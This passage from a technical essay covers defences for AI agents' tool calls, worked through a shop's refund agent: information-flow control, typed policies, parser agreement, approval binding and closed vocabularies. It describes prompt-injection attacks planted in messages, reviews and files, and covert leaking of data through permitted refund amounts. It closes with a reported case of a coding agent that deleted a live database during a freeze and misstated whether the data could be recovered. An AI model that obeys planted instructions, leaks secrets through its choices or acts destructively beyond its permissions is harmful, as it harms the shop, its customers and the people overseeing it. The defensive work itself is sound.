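Two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were in the runtime, where even a perfect verifier might not have helped. Similarly, a proof that an agent calls a payment service or other tool correctly does not protect against bugs inside that tool.

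Strict verifiers also make programs harder to write. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) notes that the verifier's error message marks where verification stopped, which may be far from the mistake. When a tool pointed a language model to the likely cause, the model repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs at the first attempt, up from 22. An agent that has to satisfy a strict checker will need error messages that do the same.

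### Following untrusted data through a program

For the shop, the main danger is not a memory error but a customer's message that influences a payment. Suppose the shop adds a third argument to the refund call, the account to pay, because some customers' cards have expired. It wants to enforce the rule that a value read from a customer's message may not decide who receives a refund. The agent's model now writes short programs, such as this one:

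```
message = read_message()
account = find_account_number(message)
refund(5021, 40, account)
```

A grammar can require an account number to be well formed, but it can't require the number to come from a particular source. Information-flow control enforces that requirement by attaching a label to every value. The shop labels whatever `read_message` returns as untrusted, and anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted. The refund tool doesn't accept an untrusted account, so the last line fails. It would succeed if the second line were `account = account_on_file(17)`.

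A message can also decide who gets the money without supplying the account number:

```
account = account_on_file(17)
if "urgent" in message:
    account = account_on_file(18)
refund(5021, 40, account)
```

Both accounts come from the shop's own records, but the message determines which one the program uses. The labels must therefore also cover values that depend on an untrusted condition. Updating labels only when a line runs is not enough. If the message doesn't contain "urgent", the program skips the line that changes the account, so the account stays marked as trusted even though the message determined its value. One solution is to stop any program that tries to change a trusted variable under an untrusted condition.

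### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines these labels with the dual-LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. One model reads the user's request and writes a program, but never receives untrusted data. A second model reads untrusted data and returns values, but cannot call tools. An instruction planted in a customer's message cannot add a tool call to the program because the program has already been written. As the program runs, CaMeL's interpreter tracks the labels and checks a policy before each call.

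CaMeL has no proof that this works, and its developers describe formalisation as a "crucial direction" for future research. Its users have to trust the interpreter as well as the labels and policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two ways for secrets to leak. One was the problem with skipped lines. The other was the loop that retries a program after a failure, which ran outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it.

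Writing the program in advance also gives only limited protection. In one test, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The model wrote a program that could call any of the agent's tools, depending on what the file said. With the policy checks switched off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which such leaks are impossible. It labels the model's conversation as well as the program's values. Once untrusted text enters a conversation, everything the model writes there, including new code, is untrusted. A program can keep its main conversation clean by making a temporary copy, clearing it, and using it to process the untrusted text.

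Their main theorem, which they proved in Lean, concerns what an attacker can change. Suppose a program runs twice with different untrusted inputs but is otherwise the same. Models are random, so each run has a probability distribution over trusted results, such as which account receives the refund. Let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities of result x in the two cases. The theorem says that there is a third function ω for which:

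```
μ(x) ≤ ω(x)  and  ν(x) ≤ ω(x)   for every result x
sum of ω(x) over all results ≤ 1
```

If one message always made the program send the refund to customer 17 and another always made it send the refund to customer 18, ω would have to be at least 1 for both results. Its sum would then be at least 2, which the theorem rules out. But suppose one message always leads to a refund for customer 17, while another does so 90% of the time and otherwise makes the program stop without a result. Then ω can equal μ. Untrusted text can therefore affect whether the program finishes, but not who receives the money if it does.

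The theorem applies to every program in the language, including code that the model writes while the agent is running. The proofs cover the actual interpreter but not the code that contacts the model over the network. They assume that whoever wrote the tools labelled the data correctly and put checks on the sensitive actions. The theorem also treats every tool and data source as part of the program, although real payment services are outside it.

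Some legitimate tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, such as paying a bill according to the instructions in a file. For these tasks, the language has an `endorse` command that marks an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value cannot cause secrets to leak, but it does let that value influence trusted actions. The shop's agent could safely endorse a refund's reason if the program allowed only "damaged", "late" or "wrong item". An attacker could then choose between only three values, and so would have at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence. Endorsing an account number, however, would defeat the shop's rule.

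Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in this language. When a program fails, the error message normally helps the model correct it, but a message from a real run could contain untrusted text. Randori therefore tests and revises its program with simulated tools until it works, then runs it with the real ones.

Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against instructions planted by an attacker. The runs covered each combination of 16 tasks, nine attacks and three models three times. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

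This result is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of the combinations required a tool call or file access that the user's task would never involve, and writing the program in advance is generally enough to stop those attacks. Randori resisted 421 of 423 attacks in the more demanding combinations.

### Language-based agent control

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) use Haskell instead of designing a new language. In their system, ELBA, the developer and the model both write Haskell. A type checker examines the model's code before it runs, and if the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Type-constrained decoding can prevent a model from writing badly typed code, but in ELBA the types also express the security policy.

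The shop could write part of its policy like this:

```
accountOnFile :: Order -> Shop Account
refund        :: Order -> Amount -> Account -> Shop ()
```

The first line means that `accountOnFile` takes an order and returns an account. The second means that `refund` needs an order, an amount and an account. The shop's library doesn't let other code create an `Account`, so the generated program can get one only from `accountOnFile`. If it uses a number from the customer's message instead, it fails the type check. The word `Shop` means that a program may use the shop's tools but have no other effects, so code that tries to write a file fails too.

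Zhou and colleagues used this method to stop an agent from inventing academic citations. The agent could add an entry to a bibliography only if it came from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. None of its 925 citations had the wrong authors, year or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier), compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

The two types enforce only part of the shop's rule, because a message could still lead the agent to look up the account for somebody else's order. For rules like this, ELBA uses LIO, an established Haskell library that tracks labels while the program runs. When an agent reads untrusted data, its permissions fall to those of the data's source. To keep its permissions unchanged, the agent can instead ask a subagent to read the data and return the answer as a sealed value. Unlike CaMeL's main model, an ELBA agent can read data and then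 write more code in response.

Zhou and colleagues proved that any property Haskell's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. They replace each agent call with an ordinary function that gets code from a model, checks its type and runs it only if it passes. The result is an ordinary Haskell program, so the original guarantee applies. The proof is on paper and assumes that the type system, the compiler and the policy library work correctly.

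AgentDojo's attacks on a simulated Slack workplace were too weak to test the policies, since all four models resisted every attack without the policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore forced subagents to treat planted instructions as their task. Between 425 and 621 of 735 attacks then failed without the policies, depending on the model, and all 735 failed with them.

### Meijer's proposal

CaMeL and LLMbda detect violations while a program is running, as does ELBA for some violations. By then, the agent may have done part of the task. Meijer (2025), in *Guardians of the Agents*, proposes checking the whole plan first. The model writes a list of tool calls in JSON before it reads any data, and nothing runs until a checker approves the list.

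In Meijer's main example, a company's policy forbids an agent to send the contents of fetched emails to an outside address. The checker looks for any path through the plan that could break this rule. If a planted instruction in a tool's description has led the model to add such a step, the checker rejects the plan before the agent fetches anything.

Meijer also wants to verify that a plan does what the user asked, which requires a precise specification. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the specification requires only that neither file exist afterwards. A plan that deletes every text file satisfies it. Meijer's solution is to require that other files remain unchanged, but the article adds this condition only to the deletion tool, where it protects files that don't match `*.txt`. The specification of the user's task needs a similar condition that protects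 every file except `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`.

The article doesn't include a soundness theorem or a test of the whole system, and it acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how writing plans in advance affects an agent's success. The approach also depends on the checking tools and the descriptions of what each tool does being correct. Meijer has since developed the proposal in two talks. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) suggests using automatic solvers to compare plans with formal business rules. In *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (Meijer, 2026), the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof with its plan, as in proof-carrying code.

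### What the guarantees cost

Enforcing policies on agents has so far prevented many legitimate tasks. The table shows how many tasks agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Test | System | With policies | Without policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2, 48 runs | Randori | 36 | not tested |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, 48 runs | CaMeL | 18 | 32 |
| Slack, four models, 21 tasks each | ELBA | 8–10 | 14–18 |
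| Slack, four models, 21 tasks each | CaMeL | 4–6 | 13–17 |

Randori's result suggests that strong guarantees need not lower success rates so much, but the comparison has weaknesses. The banking test has only 16 different tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for Randori's 75% success rate runs from about 56% to 94%. Randori also enforced only some of CaMeL's policies, which probably made its tasks easier. Part of its advantage came from the `endorse` command. When Garby and colleagues removed it, successful runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

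Some of this loss is unavoidable. Native Client could accept most ordinary programs after a modified compiler added the required instructions, and the programs still did the same work. No compiler can do this for an agent whose user wants it to pay whatever account a file names, because the policy forbids letting untrusted data decide who receives the money.

A strict checker can still be useful if the agent responds to a rejection by asking a person for approval instead of stopping. Zhou and colleagues point to research that uses such checkers to reduce the number of actions a person has to approve. The shop's agent could refund accounts on file automatically and ask a member of staff about any other account. ELBA is more flexible, but it makes more calls to the model and takes about three times as long as CaMeL.

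Somebody also has to write the labels and policies, and mistakes in them can let attacks through even when the proofs hold. LLMbda treats unlabelled data as trusted and public. If the shop adds a tool for reading product reviews and forgets to label its output, an attacker can use a review to decide who receives a refund without violating the theorem. WASP's default for SQL queries is safer because it treats unmarked text as untrusted.

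Finally, a proof covers only the property someone has stated. The shop's rule concerns the account, so a program that obeys it can still take the refund amount from the customer's message. The shop could require a trusted amount too, but then a customer could not get just 25 back for a scratched item simply by telling the agent.

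## Making sure that the checked action is the one that runs

A checker protects the shop only if the executor carries out the action that the checker examined. The checker and the payment service usually have separate parsers. If the checker reads a refund of 40 and the payment service reads a refund of 90 in the same text, the checker can correctly approve 40 and the service will still pay 90. LangSec calls this parser mismatch a parse tree differential.

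To rule this out, the shop needs the following to be true:

```
for every string s that the checker accepts:
    the structure the checker reads in s
      = the structure the executor reads in s
```

### One name with two readings

The best-known example concerns the certificates that browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right website. A certificate authority signs a certificate for a domain name after confirming that the applicant controls the domain. Sassaman and colleagues describe an applicant who requested one for a name that began with PayPal's domain and ended with the applicant's own, with a special character in between. The authority's software read the whole name as part of the applicant's domain, so the authority signed the certificate. Some browsers treated the special character as the end of the text, so they read only PayPal's domain and would accept the certificate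 for PayPal's website.

The two programs stored text in different ways, both common. One kept a count of the characters, and the other marked the end with a special character. Testing either program alone might not have revealed the problem. According to Momot and colleagues, researchers demonstrated more than 20 mismatches between the certificate libraries of the time.

SQL checkers had the same weakness. Sassaman and colleagues point out that SQLGuard used a general-purpose SQL parser and other tools used versions of the official SQL standard, although each database has its own dialect. No developer of these tools had proved that their grammar matched the database's. Even a checker with an exact copy of the database's grammar can misread a query if it turns bytes into characters differently. In a PostgreSQL flaw from 2006, a checker that treated each byte as a character could accept a string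 as plain data, while a database using several bytes per character ended the data early and read the rest as SQL.

### What the JSON standard leaves open

JSON's grammar is short and deterministic context-free, but it only determines which texts are valid, not what a program should build from them. In the current standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259), Bray (2017) recommends that the names in an object be unique but doesn't require it. Bray calls the behaviour of software that receives a repeated name "unpredictable". Many programs keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return every value. In October 2025 a reader objected that even recommending unique names contradicted a parallel JSON standard, but the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) lists the objection as rejected a day later.

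The standard also lets parsers accept extensions to JSON and limit the size and precision of numbers. Programs that store numbers in the usual 64-bit floating-point format agree exactly on whole numbers only up to about 9 quadrillion. If a shop uses 20-digit order numbers, its checker and its payment service could round the same number differently and look up different orders.

Two parsers can therefore both follow the standard and still disagree. Proving that they agree is often impossible, because equivalence is undecidable beyond the deterministic context-free class. Momot and colleagues add that it may even be impossible to show that a parser matches its own specification.

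The shop's parsers only have to agree on the strings that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects every call with a repeated name, for example, it doesn't matter which copy the payment service would have used.

### Sharing one parser, or its result

The most direct remedy is for the checker and the executor to use the same parser. Dejector did this by taking its parser from PostgreSQL. Android's developers eventually used one parser for both verifying and installing packages. A bug in a shared parser can still cause harm, but it will affect both components in the same way, so the checked action will still be the one that runs.

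This remedy assumes both components use the same version of the parser, with the same settings, on the same bytes. Dejector was tied to one revision of PostgreSQL's parser, so a database update could require a new checker. If an outside company runs the payment service, the shop may not know which parser the service uses.

Alternatively, the checker can parse the call and pass the executor the parsed result instead of the original text. The payment service would then receive the order number 5021 and the amount 40 as two values and would not need to parse anything. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) tested 17 parser and validator configurations in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* and found that most pairs disagreed on some inputs. Parsing each call once and passing on the parsed value stopped all 7,412 of their crafted inputs.

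Passing on the parsed value works only if it reaches the executor unchanged and contains no text that another program will parse later, such as a query inside a string. Passing it on is easiest when the checker and executor are part of the same program. If they run on different computers, the checker has to turn the value back into text to send it.

### Canonical forms and ambiguous input

When the checker has to send text, it can write a new version of the call from the values it parsed. Suppose the model writes:

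```
{ "arguments": { "amount": 40, "order_id": 5021 },
  "name": "refund" }
```

The checker reads this and sends the payment service the canonical form:

```
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": 5021, "amount": 40}}
```

The checker writes the new text only from what it parsed, so anything it missed in the original is dropped. The payment service still has to parse the new text, so this remedy depends on the two parsers agreeing on texts in canonical form. That is much easier than getting them to agree on all of JSON, because the shop can choose a form without repeated names, extensions or very large numbers.

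*Faramesh* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, requires every action to have exactly one canonical form, and any two proposals with the same effect to share that form. This is realistic for refunds but impossible for arbitrary shell scripts, because Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can always tell whether two programs do the same thing. Canonical forms are therefore best suited to short, structured calls.

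The checker can also reject any input that another parser might read differently. In *RFC 8259 STD 90* (2017), a blog post about the JSON standard, Bray recommends that designers of internet protocols use I-JSON, a stricter version of JSON that has the same syntax but forbids repeated names.

Rejecting ambiguous input is compatible with Postel's advice to be liberal in what a program accepts, according to Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, because Postel asked programs to tolerate technical errors only "where the meaning is still clear". Their own version of the advice begins "Be definite about what you accept." They also observe that whether a message is ambiguous depends on what other messages are possible. The designer therefore has to remove ambiguity from the whole language. A program can still safely tolerate some unexpected input,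 such as an unfamiliar error code in a fixed-length field, because it doesn't change how the program reads the rest of the message.

This remedy depends on the designer knowing where parsers differ. Repeated names are a familiar case, but a checker won't reject input because of a difference nobody has noticed. Rewriting the call gives some protection against unnoticed differences, so it makes sense to do both.

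### Binding an approval to one action

Even if both parsers agree, something may alter a call after the checker has approved it, or an agent may use an old approval for a new call. To prevent this, the checker can tie its approval to a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the approved data. If the data changes, so does the digest, and the executor rejects the call.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, presents a system called CXI that works this way:

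1. CXI puts the proposed call into canonical form. It records the call in a manifest, together with the account that will run it, the version of the policy, and the state of the system that the call will affect.
2. It checks that every sensitive field comes from a source with the authority to set it, and that a validator has approved the exact effect.
3. It uses up a permission that is valid only for this manifest, and receives a lease in return.
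4. It runs the action only with that lease.

For an SQL query, the approval covers the parsed statement, its parameters, the database schema, the role and the permitted changes. Suppose the shop approves a query on the `my_orders` view, and somebody then redefines the view to include every customer's orders. The query's text is the same, but the schema has changed, so the approval no longer applies. For a shell command, CXI records the final arguments, the environment variables, the current folder and the sandbox's rules, so the value of a variable like `$OLD` is fixed before the command runs.

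The lease also prevents the agent from using one approval to request a refund of 40 twice. But if the connection fails just after the payment service receives the request, the runtime can't tell from the lease whether the refund was made. It may have to try again, so the payment service must be able to recognise a repeated request.

In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised field, effect or call got through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169 tasks, 73 failed because the output didn't parse and 61 because no validator had authorised the effect. In the remaining 35, the action ran but didn't complete the task. These results are encouraging, but the guarantee depends on assumptions that such tests can't establish: the validators must approve only acceptable effects, CXI must correctly track what influenced each field, and every route to a tool must pass through CXI.

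A system can also bind a person's approval to a specific action. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) adapts passkeys, the cryptographic keys people use to sign in without a password. The approver signs a digest that covers the action, the website involved and a counter that increases with each signature, so nobody can reuse an old one. However, a signature proves only who approved which data. If the approval screen has its own parser, the person may see a refund of 40 but sign text that the payment service parses as a refund of 90. The screen should therefore show the parsed action that the executor will receive.

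### Finding where checks must sit

In a large program, it is hard to know whether data is checked on every route through the code. Developers could parse the data again in every function that receives it, but this would slow the program down. At LangSec's 2026 workshop, J Peter Brady and Sean Smith presented PAPI, a tool that analyses a program's code to find the smallest set of places where parsers are needed. It works out which inputs each function changes and follows the inputs from function to function. An input needs another check only if a function has changed it, because it then counts as a new value.

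Suppose the shop's software checks a refund of 40 and passes it through several functions. If one of them converts the amount into another currency, the program has to check the converted amount. PAPI analyses functions within a program, so the shop would have to look separately for changes made outside the program, for example by a gateway that rewrites calls on their way to the payment service.

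### Testing and proving that parsers agree

In differential testing, developers give two parsers the same input and compare the results to look for mismatches. They don't need to know the correct result, because any difference is worth investigating. The method can't detect a mistake that both parsers share, but such a mistake doesn't cause a mismatch.

Random text makes poor test input because parsers reject nearly all of it immediately. A grammar can generate inputs that get further. Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas used this method in PickleFuzzer to test how Python interprets pickle, a format that developers often use to save machine-learning models. A malicious pickle file can run code when someone opens it. Pickle has no full specification, so Applegate and Kellas wrote their own grammar. They found 14 new discrepancies between the three modules included with Python that interpret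 the format. Four of these could let malicious files past security scanners like those on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. *Applications of Language-Theoretic Security Towards System Security* (Ali, 2025) presents a framework that uses inputs generated from a grammar to test whether a parser is correct, and a separate method for finding mismatches.

Testing usually covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, but the shop's refund language contains just 891,000 strings, so the shop can run every one of them through both parsers. If the results always match, and the checker accepts nothing outside the language, the shop has shown that the two parsers agree on every string the checker accepts. It has to repeat the test whenever either parser changes.

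For larger languages, developers can prove that a parser follows its grammar, but getting the proved code into a real product is difficult. *Crane Lowers Rocq Safely into C++*, presented by Weaver and Korkut in January 2026, describes a tool that translates programs into C++ from Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Both work at Bloomberg, where C++ is the main programming language. Korkut told the LangSec workshop that Crane makes it practical to use verified parsers in production systems.

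Crane has no correctness proof, so a translation error could break a parser that was correct in Rocq. Weaver and Korkut decided that proving Crane correct would take too much work and force them to simplify it too far for industrial use. They aim for C++ that engineers can read and review, and they are building a differential tester to compare Crane's output with that of other translators. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), which uses Crane, states that its guarantees assume a faithful translation. RockSalt's hand translation into C leaves a similar gap.

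A verified parser in the checker doesn't prevent a mismatch if the executor's parser follows a different grammar. Verification is most useful when both components use the verified parser, or when the checker sends the executor only a canonical form that it is known to read correctly.

### When the world changes after the check

An action can stay as approved while the things it refers to change. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied approvals for automated jobs, such as installing a new version of a program on company servers. The approval usually covers one file of instructions, but the job also reads other files. In the history of 20 public software projects, 542 commits (recorded sets of changes) altered a file that the job would read. In 296 of these (55%), the approved file stayed the same, so checking only that file would have missed the change.

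These were ordinary changes, but Hossen also shows how an attacker could exploit the gap. One edit outside the approved file gave a cloud service permission to write to a storage area. Another removed the human approval that high-risk changes required. The 55% may not be typical of all software, because Hossen chose projects in which the approved file relied on others. The share also ranged from 1 of 24 commits for one kind of job to 145 of 184 for another.

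A reviewer can close this gap by approving a specific commit and requiring the job to run that commit. But any later edit then ends the approval, which is impractical for a permission meant to last for weeks. Hossen instead proposes binding the approval to all the files the job reads. In the 20 projects, this would have required a new approval after about one commit in ten.

The difficulty is in choosing which files to list. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, to write approval records. The agents calculated the digest correctly in 61 of 62 records but chose up to five different sets of files for the same task. Two records for a cloud deployment left out every file that described what to deploy. Hossen concludes that the checker should calculate the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of what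 it reads.

A digest of files can't cover the shop's orders, which change all day. Suppose the checker looks up order 5021 and finds that nobody has refunded it. A second later a member of staff refunds it by hand, and then the agent's refund also goes through. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 agent tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent relied on information that could change before it acted.

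Lilienthal and Hong reduced the delay by fusing pairs of tools, which removed the agent's reasoning step between reading and acting. In one set of tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Together with rewritten prompts and a monitor for risky pairs of calls, this lowered the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. A shorter gap gives an attacker less time, but the information can still change before the agent acts.

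*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026), a review, counted only two papers on this kind of flaw. The other paper found it in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent decides what to click but before it clicks.

For the refund, the shop can remove the gap completely by making the check part of the action. Before paying, the payment service could run this statement:

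```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded'
WHERE id = 5021 AND customer_id = 17 AND status = 'delivered'
```

The database tests the conditions and changes the row in a single step. If two refunds for the order arrive together, only one can change the row, and the service pays only when a row has changed. This is possible because one database controls the order's status. An agent that clicks on somebody else's web page can't check and act in a single step, so its designer can only keep the time between the check and the click short.

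## When a permitted action still does harm

Even when the payment service carries out exactly the call that the checker approved, the refund can be wrong. Suppose customer 17 complains that order 5021 arrived broken, and the agent writes this:

```
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": 5021, "amount": 40}}
```

Now suppose that nothing was broken and customer 17 only asked how to clean the product. The agent looks for advice in the product's reviews, where a rival of the shop has planted an instruction telling support agents to refund 40 to whoever they are talking to. The agent follows the instruction and writes exactly the same call as before.

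When an agent writes the same refund call after a real complaint and after a planted instruction, a check that examines only the call has to accept both or block both. If the agent writes such calls 990 times after real complaints and 10 times after planted instructions, accepting them all lets through 10 harmful refunds, and rejecting them all blocks 990 harmless ones. A better parser can't separate the two groups, because the text of a call doesn't include the reason the agent wrote it.

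The checker can consult other records. If it allows a refund only when there is an open complaint about the order, it will block the refund requested in the review. This works only if the agent can't open complaints itself, since an attacker could plant an instruction to do that too. The complaint record also shows only that customer 17 complained, not that the order arrived broken.

### A valid value that is the wrong one

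Suppose customer 17 also has an order 5012, which arrived intact. If the agent confuses the two order numbers and refunds 5012, the call still fits the grammar. Even a schema that lists only customer 17's orders will accept it.

The shop can catch some wrong values by comparing them with its records. It can reject a refund larger than the order's total, or one for an order that hasn't arrived. But if the customer asked for 25 because of a scratch and the agent refunds 40, nothing in the `orders` table shows the mistake. The only evidence is in the conversation, which is in ordinary language.

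### Harm spread over many calls

Suppose the shop rounds its limit up to 100 per refund. An agent that makes 500 refunds can then pay out 50,000 without breaking the limit once. To prevent this, the checker has to remember what it has already approved:

```
accept refund(order_id, amount) only if
    paid_today + amount ≤ 500

after accepting:
    paid_today = paid_today + amount
```

A finite automaton could enforce this rule by reading the day's calls as one long string, because the running total is always a whole number from 0 to 500. A limit of 100 for each order is much harder to express this way. With 9,000 possible order numbers, the automaton would need to distinguish 101⁹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of totals. A database can enforce that limit with one row per order.

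All copies of the checker must share one running total, and the database must check and increase it in a single step. Otherwise, two copies could both read a total of 450 and each approve a refund of 40, which would bring the day's total to 530 when the limit is 500. The total must also cover the right period and the right people, because a limit of 500 per conversation allows 5,000 over ten conversations.

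Some harmful sequences of actions involve no quantity that a checker could total. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later runs a command that opens the repository to every user. Either step could be reasonable alone. To catch the combination, a checker would have to track where the sensitive file is and who can read it. Siu and colleagues say that current checks don't model how such changes accumulate.

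### Free text inside a permitted field

The shop also needs a way to handle requests that its refund grammar doesn't allow, such as a refund of 400. It could give the agent a tool called `escalate(order_id, note)`, which passes the request to staff with a short note. Staff can pay any amount. If a planted instruction leads the agent to write that a manager has already approved 400, a busy staff member may pay it. The agent has then caused a refund of four times the limit, although every call it made was valid.

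A message to a customer can do harm in the same way, for example by promising money the shop doesn't owe or asking for a card number. Limiting the length hardly helps, because lower-case letters and spaces alone can form about 10²⁸⁶ different 200-character strings, and no grammar can separate the true ones from the false.

The fixed list of refund reasons avoided this problem by removing the free text. Staff need more detail than a listed reason to judge an unusual request, but that detail doesn't have to come from the model. The shop's software can show them the order total, delivery status and customer's message, and mark the agent's note as unverified. Staff could still believe a false note, but they would be able to compare it with the order details and the customer's message.

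### Information carried by permitted choices

An agent can also reveal information through its choice of permitted values. Suppose it can read the `fraud_score` column, which customers aren't allowed to see. If a customer persuades it to reveal the score, it could issue a refund of 37 to signal a score of 37. The grammar would accept the call because the amount is allowed and the call contains no forbidden field.

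A finite language limits how much a single call can reveal. A choice among n strings carries at most log₂ n bits, so for the original refund grammar the limit is:

```
log₂ 891,000 ≈ 19.8 bits per call
```

A 16-digit card number takes about 53.2 bits, so three refund calls could carry one if the recipient saw every field. If the recipient sees only the amount, each call carries at most log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits, so sending the card number would take nine calls. The shop could lower the number of bits per call by allowing only a few fixed amounts. Information-flow checks can instead reject any call that a secret has influenced, and a database role that can't read the secret keeps it from reaching the calls at all.

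### What a context-aware check would need

Siu and colleagues define security as a relation between an action and its context. The context includes the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and their results, its memory, the state of outside systems, the sources it can trust, and everyone's permissions. An action is secure only if it meets four conditions, which the paper illustrates with a cooking assistant:

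| Condition | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | the agent's actions as a whole pursue an authorised goal | buying a pan when the user wanted ingredients |
| Action alignment | each action serves that goal | recording conversations in order to suggest recipes |
| Source authorisation | instructions come from an authorised source | paying with a card that a recipe website chose |
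| Data isolation | data goes only where permissions allow | telling one user another user's grocery budget |

A parser is most useful for data isolation because it can identify where a call will send data and which fields it contains, though another component has to record where the data came from. For the two kinds of alignment, a parser helps only if the designer knows in advance what the task requires. The shop could leave `refund` out of the language when a customer is only tracking a parcel, but it couldn't list every action that would be inappropriate during a complaint.

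A parser can do almost nothing to check source authorisation, because the text of a call doesn't show whose instruction produced it. A designer can sometimes avoid the need for this check by not letting the model choose the value, which is why the shop takes the customer number from the login session.

The framework has to allow for legitimate instructions from strangers. If a user says to follow a recipe from a website, the website may set the oven temperature. Siu and colleagues therefore excuse an unauthorised source if the action serves the user's goal. In simplified form, their definition is:

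```
secure = the run so far serves the goal
     and the action serves the goal
     and (every source of instructions is authorised
          or the action serves the goal)
     and every flow of data is permitted
```

This formula is flawed because its second line already requires the action to serve the goal, so the condition on sources can never fail by itself. In the payment card example, Siu and colleagues accept that paying serves the goal but still call the action a violation, even though it is secure under their formula. A rule for individual fields would handle the case better. CXI, the system that ties approvals to exact actions, requires each sensitive field to come from a source with the authority to set it, so a website could choose the temperature but not the card.

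The conditions are also much easier to state than to test. Identifying which text caused a model to act is an unsolved research problem, and deciding whether an action serves a goal requires judgement. Siu and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and found that the documented attacks all violate at least one condition, but they don't claim that the list is complete. Their framework specifies the information a checker would need, most of which is missing from the call.

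### Making the worst permitted action tolerable

A designer can still usefully limit the harm by restricting the language until even the worst statement it allows is tolerable. Suppose the shop allows refunds only to the account on file, at most once per order, and at most 500 a day in total. If staff review the refunds every week, the shop can lose at most 3,500 before somebody notices, whatever the agent's reasons for each refund.

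For refunds, a daily limit is a good answer to the objection about purpose, but it has to leave room for honest use. If a faulty batch leads to 60 genuine refunds of 40 in one day, the shop owes 2,400, and a limit of 500 blocks most of them. Raising the limit to 2,400 would let an attacker take that much on any day.

The approach works less well when the harm can't be small, as when an agent deletes the whole `orders` table. The designer can sometimes substitute an action that staff can undo, such as moving orders to an archive. But nobody can undo the disclosure of a card number, so the only acceptable language is one in which the agent can't disclose it.

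### A closed vocabulary between agents

The idea has had a fairly demanding test in conversations between agents, where almost any sentence could be an attempt at manipulation. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, studied a personal assistant that deals with other companies' agents to plan a trip, find a home or buy insurance. They put a filter between the two sides:

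1. A language model converts each incoming message into JSON, using a fixed vocabulary of fields such as `price_per_night` and `star_rating`.
2. An ordinary program removes any field or value that the vocabulary doesn't allow.
3. The program replaces names with labels, so that a hotel whose name contains an instruction reaches the assistant as `hotel_3`.

An attacker may be able to manipulate the model in the first step, but the program still checks the model's output. In one example, an estate agent's software pressed the assistant to buy a property that was $35,000 over budget. The assistant received only facts such as the property's type, price and number of bedrooms, and asked for something cheaper.

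A second filter makes the user's data less precise before it reaches the assistant, for instance by replacing a home address with "the Paris area". The vocabularies had between 112 and 217 fields, and a language model derived them from examples of harmless conversations.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters with 864 attacks. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of attacks that manipulated its behaviour fell from 60.4% to 3.4%, and the share that extracted private data fell from 84.7% to 10.2%. The closed vocabulary accounted for most of the improvement against manipulation. On travel tasks, even without the second filter, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 55.3% to 1.1%.

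The assistants mostly stayed as useful with the filters as without them, and some improved. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which in the privacy tests covered 90.5% of the required parts of a travel plan without the filters and 86.7% with them, though the margins of error overlap. Usefulness could fall more in work such as programming, where a closed vocabulary would leave out much of what the agents need to discuss.

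The attacks that still succeeded resemble the ways to get around the shop's refund grammar. In about three-quarters of the remaining manipulation cases, the other agent offered a real product that the user didn't need, usually an insurance add-on. The offer was valid, so the program accepted it. An invented price would also pass if it were within the permitted range. Some private details leaked as free text inside a permitted field for recent insurance claims. Abdelnabi and colleagues add that several vague facts, such as a region, an allergy and a family's size, could together identify a person.

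In the other quarter of those cases, the assistant made the mistake without outside influence. One user asked it to tell a manager about an absence, and it also sent details of the holiday.

### Agents that misuse what they can do

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with Replit's coding agent. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin discovered on the ninth day that the agent had deleted a live company database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent wrote that it couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually. OECD's incident record, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), however, describes the loss as permanent.

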